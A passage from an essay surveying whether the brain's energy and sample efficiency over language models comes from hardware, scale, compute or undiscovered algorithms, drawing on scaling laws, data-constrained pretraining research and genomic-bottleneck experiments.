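Much of the hardware difference comes from moving data. A synapse both stores and applies the strength of a connection, so that strength doesn't have to be moved. An H100 keeps up to 80 gigabytes of parameters in memory next to the processor, but the cache on the processor itself holds only 50 megabytes. The parameters therefore have to pass through the processor again for every token a language model generates. For a model with 10 billion one-byte parameters, that is 10 gigabytes per token. The memory can deliver 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass takes about 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 20 microseconds, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

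Companies get round this by batching, which means answering many users at once so that each parameter is fetched once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy needed to fetch the parameters and m is the extra energy needed for each request. If k is 100 units and m is 1, a single request uses 101 units per token, but each request in a batch of 100 uses 2. A brain doesn't need batching and can't use it. A robot reacting to its own surroundings has no other users to batch with, so this part of the brain's advantage matters more for robots than for chatbots.

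It also matters less for training, because training uses very large batches. Training loses more energy to high-precision arithmetic. The size of a synapse, which reflects its strength, carries about 4.7 bits of information, whereas AI chips have traditionally used 16 or 32 bits per number. The energy needed for a multiplication rises faster than the number of bits. Chips can now run many trained models with 4-bit parameters.

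Sparse signalling also saves energy. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a typical neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 spikes a second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. In any given millisecond, about one synapse in 1,400 has a signal to process. A chip that updated every connection each millisecond would do 1,400 times as many operations, nearly all of them multiplications by zero. Newer chips can skip some of these. The saving is hard to classify as either hardware or algorithm, because it requires both a mostly silent network and a machine that uses no energy on silent connections.

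Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, counting each spike at a synapse as one operation. Most of the 170 AI chips in his survey fall below the low end of that range, but some that use 4-bit and 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. If the trend in chip efficiency continues, he expects the gap could close within about ten years. Training would then take much less energy without any change in how the machines learn.

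He also argues that the usual comparison of a 20-watt brain with a chip that draws hundreds of watts is misleading because it ignores how much each produces. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Assuming two tokens per word, 12 language models running on H100 or newer B200 chips used significantly less energy per word. This holds only when the chips process many requests together, and it counts all of the brain's energy use toward talking, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp replies that the brain has to do those other jobs.

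A different estimate allows a rough check on his result. Ostrovsky puts a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, in which time a person could say 360 words. So a chatbot that writes about a page uses energy in the same range as a person, and agents that reason at length before answering use considerably more.

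Learning, by contrast, takes a person less energy than training takes a large model. According to Olin-Ammentorp, 25 years of human life at 100 watts uses about as much energy as training a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch, and a model of that size is small by current standards. He attributes part of the difference to the fact that training adjusts every parameter on all the data, whereas the brain changes mainly the regions involved in a particular experience. If he is right, part of the energy difference comes from the algorithm. But he doesn't estimate how much, and he says nobody has yet found a selective method that works for large language models.

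### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, which is a much stronger claim than that the brain uses its compute well. He offers the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes takes it to be more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out with random connections. Even someone who rejects that, he says, should accept that the design of the whole brain is simple enough to fit in the genome, and that it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which life on the savannah can't have directly prepared them for. Someone learning to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled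 robot also improves rapidly within a few hours, without any change to the brain's design.

Byrnes also argues that nobody knows what this algorithm is. There are dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and they contradict one another. He says a correct and complete theory could be turned into a program that sees, talks and starts companies, but the existing simulations are toys. He concludes that a very different learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He thinks AI companies are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

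The cortex proves that a physical system can learn as people do with 20 watts of power and a childhood's experience. It is weaker evidence about where that ability comes from. In the maze experiments by Zheng and colleagues, mice without a neocortex still learned the route to water, so at least some fast learning doesn't depend on the cortex. The failure to simulate the cortex isn't strong evidence of a powerful learning algorithm either. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Compute wasn't the obstacle, and few people would take that failure as evidence that the worm has a powerful learning algorithm.

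The success of the brain's algorithm also doesn't show that present algorithms will fail. Byrnes says he doesn't expect language models to reach superhuman intelligence through any amount of scaling or further training, and that he won't argue for this in the essay. Someone who thinks they will reach it can accept everything he says about the cortex and conclude only that there are two ways to get there.

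One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He adds that researchers were confused for decades about causal inference (working out from data what causes what) until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but they don't show that there is a simple learning algorithm left to find.

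A study that Carlsmith cites gives Byrnes better support. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They could observe and alter any part of it, but the methods still failed to reveal how it processes information. If neuroscience can't explain a chip like that, its failure to explain the cortex doesn't mean the cortex is hopelessly complicated.

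### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes guesses that roughly one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics card in a home computer, could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that the training would take 1,000 times less compute than training language models took in 2022. He says the guess is based on many opinions about what the brain computes. As one piece of evidence, he notes that two types of language model, LSTMs and transformers, improve with compute at different rates, so a new algorithm could improve at yet another rate.

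Byrnes's guess implies a total of roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the compute in the largest training runs of 2022, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if compute grew fivefold a year over the three years to Grok 4. An RTX 4090, a top gaming card of that period, can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second and would finish in a year and a half. The total is slightly below the 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP that a brain would use by age 18 at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. So for Byrnes to be right, either the lowest estimate of the brain's compute must be about right, or a program must be able to do the brain's job with fewer operations.

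The second possibility is plausible. A processor can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need far more steps to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, someone who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly, without simulating neurons. But we can't calculate how much computing this would save without knowing the algorithm, so it isn't evidence that one card is enough.

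Memory is a more concrete problem for the one-card guess. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that at 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes. That is 2,500 to 25,000 times the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090. (How well the number of synapses measures the size of a model is a separate dispute.) When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, Carlsmith reports, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed for the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. For the one-card guess to be right, most of the brain's storage must be redundant. Some of it surely is. Each patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. But this example covers only part of the brain, and total storage has to shrink by a factor of thousands.

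Graphics cards also reach their advertised speed only on large, dense blocks of arithmetic. If a program couldn't skip the silent synapses and had to update all of them every millisecond, it would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, based on Carlsmith's synapse count. At one FLOP per update, that would take at least 1,200 gaming cards, even if their memory were unlimited. A chip designed for sparse signals would do better, but it isn't the kind of card found in a home computer.

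Byrnes's guess for training follows from his guess for running if the algorithm learns as it runs, from as much experience as a person has. A card that can run such an algorithm at human speed can also train it, but the training takes 18 years. To finish in a year and a half, the card would have to run 12 times as fast as a person or learn from a twelfth of the experience. Faster running works for text and simulations but not for a robot that has to drop real cups. A laboratory that had not yet found the algorithm would need many runs to find it, so the search could take far more compute even if the final training fitted on one card.

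## Can larger models and more compute replace data?

The brain's size could explain some of its sample efficiency without any better way of learning, because larger networks generally need less data to reach a given error. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the leading AI models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, and the LessWrong post uses a rumoured figure of 10 trillion for one of the largest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large as these models.

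The LessWrong post adds a reason why brains and AI models would differ in this way. An AI company has limited compute and can always collect more text, so it divides its compute between a larger network and more data. An animal can't get more data than fits in its lifetime, but it can grow more synapses if it eats enough.

Equating a synapse with a parameter is a guess that could be wrong in either direction. A synapse stores fewer bits than a typical parameter does during training, and most synapses do something other than language. But if dendrites do a lot of useful computation, one synapse could be equivalent to several parameters. A tenfold error here would not undermine the size argument, because the more serious objection applies even to an infinitely large network.

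### How much data an infinitely large network would save

That objection, which Patel makes, relies on the best-known scaling law. Researchers at DeepMind published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with infinite N and D, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data.

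The original constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula with those constants fitted the data poorly. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The correction changes α from 0.339 to 0.348 and β from 0.285 to 0.366.

A larger network reduces only the size term, A/N^α. It does nothing about the data term, B/D^β, so there is a limit to how much data it can replace. To find the limit, start with a compute-optimal model, one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with fixed compute, making the network 1% larger means using 1% less data. That lowers the size term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

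α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. If the network now becomes infinitely large, the size term vanishes. The data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

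This is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same law to newer models and text, and its constants (α = 0.283, β = 0.435) also give 8.5. Patel rounds the figure to 10. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than AI models, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

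He also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That's true of any constants close to the measured ones. If α and β are equal, an infinite network reduces the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/β), so β would have to be about 0.06 for that factor to reach 100,000. The fitted values are about five times that or more.

Going from 5 trillion parameters to a brain-sized 100 trillion would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4, which is less than an infinite network would save. Under the corrected law, even an infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million tokens would only match a 54-million-parameter model trained on 1.4 billion tokens. That is a very weak language model, so by this law the brain's size can't explain how people learn language from so few words.

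### Where the objection is weaker

The limit of 7 or 8.5 holds only for compute-optimal models, which are trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Companies often train small models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens has seen 2,000 tokens per parameter, and nearly all of its avoidable loss comes from its small size. The table shows how much less data a larger model would need to reach the same loss.

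| Starting model | New size | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times larger | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Compute-optimal | Infinite | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | Infinite | 81 times | 175 times |

Most of the saving in the last row doesn't require an infinite network. Under the corrected law, a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss with about 650 billion tokens, or 25 times less data. Much of the difference in data use between a child and a small commercial model is therefore due to a company's decision to save on running costs. The networks on board self-driving cars are small for a similar reason. The leading models Patel has in mind are different. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need 100 trillion tokens,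 which is within the range he gives for their training data.

The formula is also least reliable for a very large network with very little data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that it is accurate when size and data are in balance but off by several percent when they are far out of balance. They get a better fit by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that size and data interact. Patel's expression for the saving, (1 + β/α)^(1/β), still holds, because two models with equal sums have the same loss whatever k is. But α and β have to be refitted, which could change the size of the saving.

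Some direct evidence comes from models trained on very little data for their size, and it doesn't support the size argument. Five runs in the Chinchilla data had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that their losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. A person who has heard or read 200 million tokens and has 100 trillion synapses has 0.000002 tokens per synapse. If the trend in those five runs continued down to that ratio, simply enlarging a network would save less data than the scaling law predicts.

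The law's most important limit is that it describes only one training recipe, in which the model reads each token once. Other recipes can have different curves, and researchers have started looking for ones that work when data is scarce.

### A better recipe for 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train a model when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. The question is practical because, by the estimates they cite, web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's figure for what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

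The standard recipe was to enlarge the network and train it on the same text several times. Both lowered the loss at first but then raised it, because the network began to memorise the training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 43.

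Then they increased the weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The usual setting is 0.1, but for the larger models the best one was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With this change and some retuning, bigger networks did better again, and the loss followed a simple curve:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02 (N in billions of parameters)

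An infinitely large network would reach a loss of 3.43, which the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to match. The 1.4-billion-parameter model that was actually trained already did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much data.

This curve is evidence against the idea that size alone makes the brain data-efficient. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is only about 0.035 above its limit, so the curve predicts that going to 100 trillion would barely lower it. That prediction extrapolates from four model sizes, the largest 70,000 times smaller than the brain, but testing it is feasible. Training a 100-trillion-parameter network for eight passes over 200 million tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Memory would be harder to provide, since the parameters alone, at two bytes each, would fill about 2,500 H100s.

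Kim and colleagues got better results by training several networks than by training one larger network. In an ensemble, each network starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order, and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size. One proposed explanation is that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the data, and different networks rely on different clues. The ensemble worked best when each network was somewhat overfitted, with more passes over the text and less weight decay than would be best for a single network.

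An ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large networks would reach a loss of 3.17, or a typical probability of 1 in 24 for the correct token. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. This is the main result, but it comes from fitting one curve to the limits of other curves. For the best ensemble actually built, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, the factor was 3.75.

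An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token, but a single network can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate text, then trained a new network on a mixture of that text and the original. The new network was one-eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83% of its improvement. More surprisingly, when a single network generated the text, a new network of the same size trained this way did better than the first. This process adds no new facts about the world, so the first network can't have learned everything useful from the 200 million tokens.

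### Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to reach the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. That is about 75 million words, a little less than the usual estimate of how many a 12-year-old has encountered. In the unlimited track, entrants can use 64 H100s for a week, roughly 100,000 times the compute of an ordinary single pass over the text. The starting entry, a single 2.7-billion-parameter network with heavy weight decay, trained for 47 minutes and reached a loss of 3.402. The next day, an ensemble of eight networks reached 3.264. Within about a week, further changes to the network and longer training had lowered the loss to 3.126. In the last of these entries, each new network in the ensemble also learned from the predictions of the previous one.

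In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of networks with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, using a tenth as much data. This saving isn't directly comparable with the factor of 5.17, because Kim and colleagues had already tuned their baseline for model size and repeated passes over the data, which account for part of Q Labs' saving.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Q Labs and Princeton, raised the saving to 12.9 times. It describes a way to build an ensemble with less compute. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the training steps within one long run, instead of training every member from the beginning. Small steps let the network settle, a copy is saved, and large steps then move the network away from that solution. Each copy learns from the previous one as well as from the text. At the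 end, a small amount of held-out text is used to set how much weight each copy gets. Some copies that are mediocre on their own still improve the ensemble because they correct the others' mistakes. This method needed 56 passes over the data to match an ensemble that had used 256.

More compute helped much less after that. The new method reduced the data needed by a factor of about 12 at 256 passes and 12.9 at 960 passes, so almost four times the compute reduced it by only about another 7%. That could mean this method is near its limit, as the algorithmic explanation predicts, though the next method might have a higher limit.

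The resulting models are still far from a 12-year-old. The largest ensemble answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gets about 25%. An ordinary model would need about 13 times as much text to do as well, so this is real progress in sample efficiency. But a child who has heard a similar number of words can also hold a conversation and follow a story. (The child has also seen the world and gone to school.)

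### Repeating and rewriting the text

The simplest way to use more compute on the same text is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), as described in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that training on the same text for up to four passes is almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit drops off quickly after that.

Qin and colleagues show that the drop depends on how much data there is. They measure what a repeated token is worth as a fraction of a fresh one, and find that the total value of repetition has a ceiling. Their fitted formula implies that for a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, endless repetition is worth about as much as adding 22 times the original amount of fresh text. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, it is worth only about two times the original amount. The second number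 is an extrapolation, since they tested models only up to 600 million parameters, but the direction is clear. Repetition helps more with the amount of data a child gets than with the larger amounts AI companies use.

Kim and colleagues are more optimistic about the savings from weight decay and ensembles. They tested four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and predict that the saving will stay about the same with more data. Both could be right, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats the text. But Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 10,000 times more than their largest dataset, so nobody knows whether a fivefold saving would hold for a leading model.

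Compute can also produce new versions of the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training on the rewritten and original text together cut the data needed by a factor of 1.48. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next raised that factor to 1.80, and the gains added to those from ensembles. However, the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned from trillions of tokens. Some of its knowledge could have leaked into the new text, so the student model may have in effect used more than 200 million tokens of data. The researchers argue that this isn't the main cause of the gains, partly because stronger students gained more from the rewriting, but they didn't have enough data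 to train a capable rewriter from scratch.

The LessWrong post describes a method that mostly avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the text generator on the same documents as the final model, though they used an outside program to pair documents on similar subjects. They taught the generator to write one document in each pair from the other, then had it produce new ones. On a set of question-answering tests, this recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique data would have brought.

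Rewriting training text also has limits. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reviews an experiment with more than a thousand models in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text. Training on rewritten text alone worked less well than training on natural text. In another experiment the paper reviews, the benefit of artificial mathematics text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens.

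Artificial data can help even when it contains no language. Lee and colleagues (2026), also in the LessWrong post, first trained a network to predict grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, with a different rule for each sequence. After 160 million tokens of grids, the network learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It also did better than a network that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The grids can't have taught it words or facts, so they probably taught it to work out a rule from context and keep applying it, which is a prior in the sense used here. In this case, better data efficiency also saved compute.

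### Is this an algorithm or more compute?

These results could support either explanation. Kim and colleagues call their methods "simple algorithmic improvements", which is accurate because running the old training method for longer doesn't achieve the same reduction in data. But their methods mostly use extra compute to reduce the data needed, and weight decay and ensembles are decades old. The scale explanation allows for modest extensions of current methods, so these would count as support for it.

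The improvement required both a better algorithm and more compute. The old recipe overfits when given a lot of compute, as the 1.4-billion-parameter model did, and the new recipe is no better when given little. Mandal and colleagues compared several ways of using four passes over the 100 million tokens. One network that made all four passes had a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four networks that made one pass each had a much worse loss of 3.687.

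The LessWrong post argues roughly the same thing. It predicts that most future gains in sample efficiency will require extra compute per example, whether for repetition, artificial text or imagined practice. If so, the brain's sample efficiency isn't a reason to expect that human-level AI could be trained on one gaming GPU.

Byrnes replied in the comments that tricks such as repeated passes are "somewhat off-topic" when we compare people with machines. A person replaying a memory isn't paying attention to anything new, so replay takes time away from new experience. A machine that makes 960 passes over 100 million tokens reads 96 billion tokens, about 480 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. If each pass counts as experience, the machine has hardly become more sample-efficient.

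Whether each pass should count depends on what a brain does when it hears a sentence once. The 960-pass run took roughly 1 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 10^13 for each distinct token. The central estimate of the brain's total compute for each token heard or read is roughly 100 to 300 times higher. The Slowrun models now train on about as many words as a child encounters, but they have still used less compute than even the low estimate for a brain by age 18. So the brain could be doing in one hearing what the model does in hundreds of passes. Another commenter similarly suggested that people might run many fast, unconscious simulations of what they experience. Byrnes doesn't find that plausible, and there is no measurement that would settle it.

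In theory, compute can replace far more data than any of these methods do. Ray Solomonoff described an idealised prediction method in 1964, now called Solomonoff induction, that starts with every possible computer program. It discards the programs that contradict the data so far and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the rest, where each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If a program K bits long generated the data, the method's total loss on any amount of data is at most K bits more than that of someone who knew that program from the start. It therefore needs a lot of data only if what it has to learn is complicated.

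Nobody can run Solomonoff's method. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a 12-letter word stored as text. Running each for 1,000 steps would take about 2.5 million times as many operations as training Grok 4, and a program that produces something like English would be much longer than 100 bits. Some programs also never finish, and there is no general way to tell which. Mandal and colleagues cite Solomonoff as their inspiration, since an ensemble also averages over several explanations of the same data. But their ensemble has at most a few hundred models, all with the same design, and they weight the models by how well each predicts held-out text because they can't compute which explanation is shortest.

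Solomonoff induction, which searches through all programs, is a proof that a learner with unlimited compute could be extremely sample-efficient. The proof doesn't extend to larger versions of today's networks, because training a network only adjusts one set of parameters step by step. The unsolved problem is to find a method between these two that a real computer can run, and such a method would reasonably count as a new algorithm.

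### What algorithmic progress has saved so far

According to a well-known estimate, language models trained with 2023 algorithms could reach a given performance with 22,000 times less compute than those trained with 2012 algorithms. The estimate doesn't measure how much text either needed, so it doesn't show whether better algorithms are closing the data gap.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold saving in compute. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two, and all those tested cut it by less than a factor of ten combined. The large gains came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. Replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer cut compute by a factor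 of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a better one. Extrapolating from small models to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold saving, with the move to transformers contributing a factor of 352.

Another factor of 3.7 came from the Chinchilla law. Before 2022, many researchers followed an earlier scaling law that recommended larger networks and less text. Chinchilla showed that they could reach the same loss with less compute by training smaller networks on more text. So one of the largest algorithmic advances on the list made AI less data-efficient. Training small models on 2,000 tokens per parameter goes further in the same direction. Patel says it isn't clear that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and these studies can't refute him because they don't measure sample efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also left better selection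 of training data out of their totals because the published estimates were too uncertain.

Slow progress in data efficiency is only weak evidence that such progress is hard, because companies had plenty of text and good reason to save compute instead. Once people started trying, the tenfold data saving in Slowrun took a few weeks. The transformer changed how fast models improve with scale, so Patel's "different scaling curve" would have a precedent.

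According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to develop learning methods that need far less data. It is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, which nearly all current networks use to adjust their parameters step by step. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that need 100 times less data.

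Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. That is close to the raw ratio of words, which overstates the difference. To reach even the low end of that estimate, a method trained on Slowrun's 100 million tokens would have to match an ordinary model trained on 10 trillion. Mandal and colleagues' method, trained on the same 100 million, matches an ordinary model trained on about 1.3 billion.

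## What does evolution give animals before they start learning?

The networks in Slowrun start from random parameters, while an animal's brain starts with at least some structure. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from rules in the genome for wiring up the nervous system, rather than from clever learning algorithms. He thinks this is the main reason young animals can do so much with so little experience.

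Zador's argument starts from how little time many animals have to learn. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and colts walk within hours. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. Zador also mentions squirrels that jump from tree to tree within months of birth, but a few months leave plenty of time to practise. The best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents, so they can't have copied the design from the adults that raised them.

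Zador also explains why evolution would favour innate abilities. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

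Many abilities are partly inherited and partly learned. Rats have place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and these form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The pup inherits the ability to make maps but learns what is on them. This is similar to the case of the mice that learned a dark maze in a night but took 18 days to learn to turn a wheel.

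The argument is weaker for humans. Zador calls them an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Infants take about a year and thousands of falls to learn to walk well. If evolution explains how a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours, it must have supplied something more general than a ready-made behaviour.

### How much knowledge fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. To list the brain's wiring, it would have to name the target of every connection. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits:

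10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if none of the genome were needed to build the body. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, but the genome is still about 17,000 times too small. Only very simple animals have few enough synapses for the genome to specify each one. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has about 7,000, and its wiring is largely the same from worm to worm.

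In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the size of the genome to reject the idea that evolution did our pretraining for us. He gives that size as 3 gigabytes, four times the correct figure, so his argument is stronger than he makes it. A model with 5 trillion two-byte parameters takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the genome's actual size.

But 750 megabytes is a lot compared with what people learn from language. A person hears and reads 200 million tokens by adulthood, which contain about 100 megabytes of information at 4 bits per token. The genome could hold more than seven times that. If only 1% or 2% of the genome mattered to the brain, that part would still hold roughly a tenth as much information as the language does. So the genome has room for a substantial prior, but not nearly enough to specify a finished adult brain.

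A short rule can also produce a large structure. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", is also short, but following it takes an enormous amount of practice. An animal that has to walk within hours needs rules that produce a working circuit directly.

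The genome's small size is consistent with two different views. Zador concludes that the genome holds compressed behaviour, whereas Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, takes its small size as evidence that the brain runs a simple learning algorithm.

### Putting a skill through the bottleneck

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a skill can survive this much compression (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). In their experiments, a small network stands in for the genome and generates the weights (connection strengths) of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair builds the large network.

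The researchers trained the large network on its task for several steps, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, which it could only do approximately. They rebuilt the large network from this approximation and repeated the cycle. Over many rounds, this favours solutions that both work well and follow a pattern simple enough for the small network to store.

For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A generating network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a large network that scored 94% before it was trained on any digits. A generating network with only 613 parameters produced one that scored 79%, compared with 10% for random guessing. On colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76% before training, compared with 89% after full training. A network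 for the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, the reported success was at only 4.9-fold compression.

These results weaken Patel's argument from storage, because they show that a genome far too small to list a network's parameters can still pass on much of what the network does. But a compact rule can't capture everything. It can capture the patterns involved in recognising digits, but not the vocabulary of French or the details of a court case. The brain would also need more than 100 times as much compression as the BeamRider network, although larger networks may compress further because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. And the method copies learned weights back into the "genome", which biological evolution can't do, so the results don't show that natural selection would find such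 genomes.

The inherited skill didn't make the networks learn faster, which surprised Shuvaev and colleagues. The photograph network needed less data to reach a given accuracy than a network that started with random weights, but only because it started further along the same learning curve.

Whether a head start helps with a new task depends on how similar the tasks are. A network generated for the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data, compared with 20 for a random network. But a network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than a random one.

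### Inherited goals

Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define the errors a learner tries to reduce. He says Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who runs Convergent Research, argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important of the two.

Evolution gives animals innate preferences, which act like the reward function in reinforcement learning, the rule that decides which outcomes count as good or bad. These preferences could take up very little of the genome. Blood attracts sharks and the smell of fox urine repels rats without either animal having to learn the response. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. They still have to learn to tell faces apart, but this preference could lead them to look at faces thousands of times, which would give them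 the data they need.

An experiment with a simple video game suggests how much a reward function can matter. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used a game that gives no points until the player finishes it. A standard reinforcement learning program didn't come close to finishing after 10 million steps. A program also rewarded for curiosity, that is, for reaching situations it had predicted badly, finished in about 4 million. Engineers can write such a reward in a few lines of code, and evolution could presumably encode something similar.

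People finished the same game in about 3,000 actions, however. The curiosity reward made the game solvable for the machine, but it still needed more than 1,000 times as much practice. (Newer programs need far less practice than this one did.)

### Would a better learning rule help?

Evolution could also have found a better way to adjust synapses than backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all current neural networks. Backpropagation runs the input forward through the layers and compares the output with the right answer. It then sends the error back layer by layer, multiplying it by the same weights that carried the signal forward, to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

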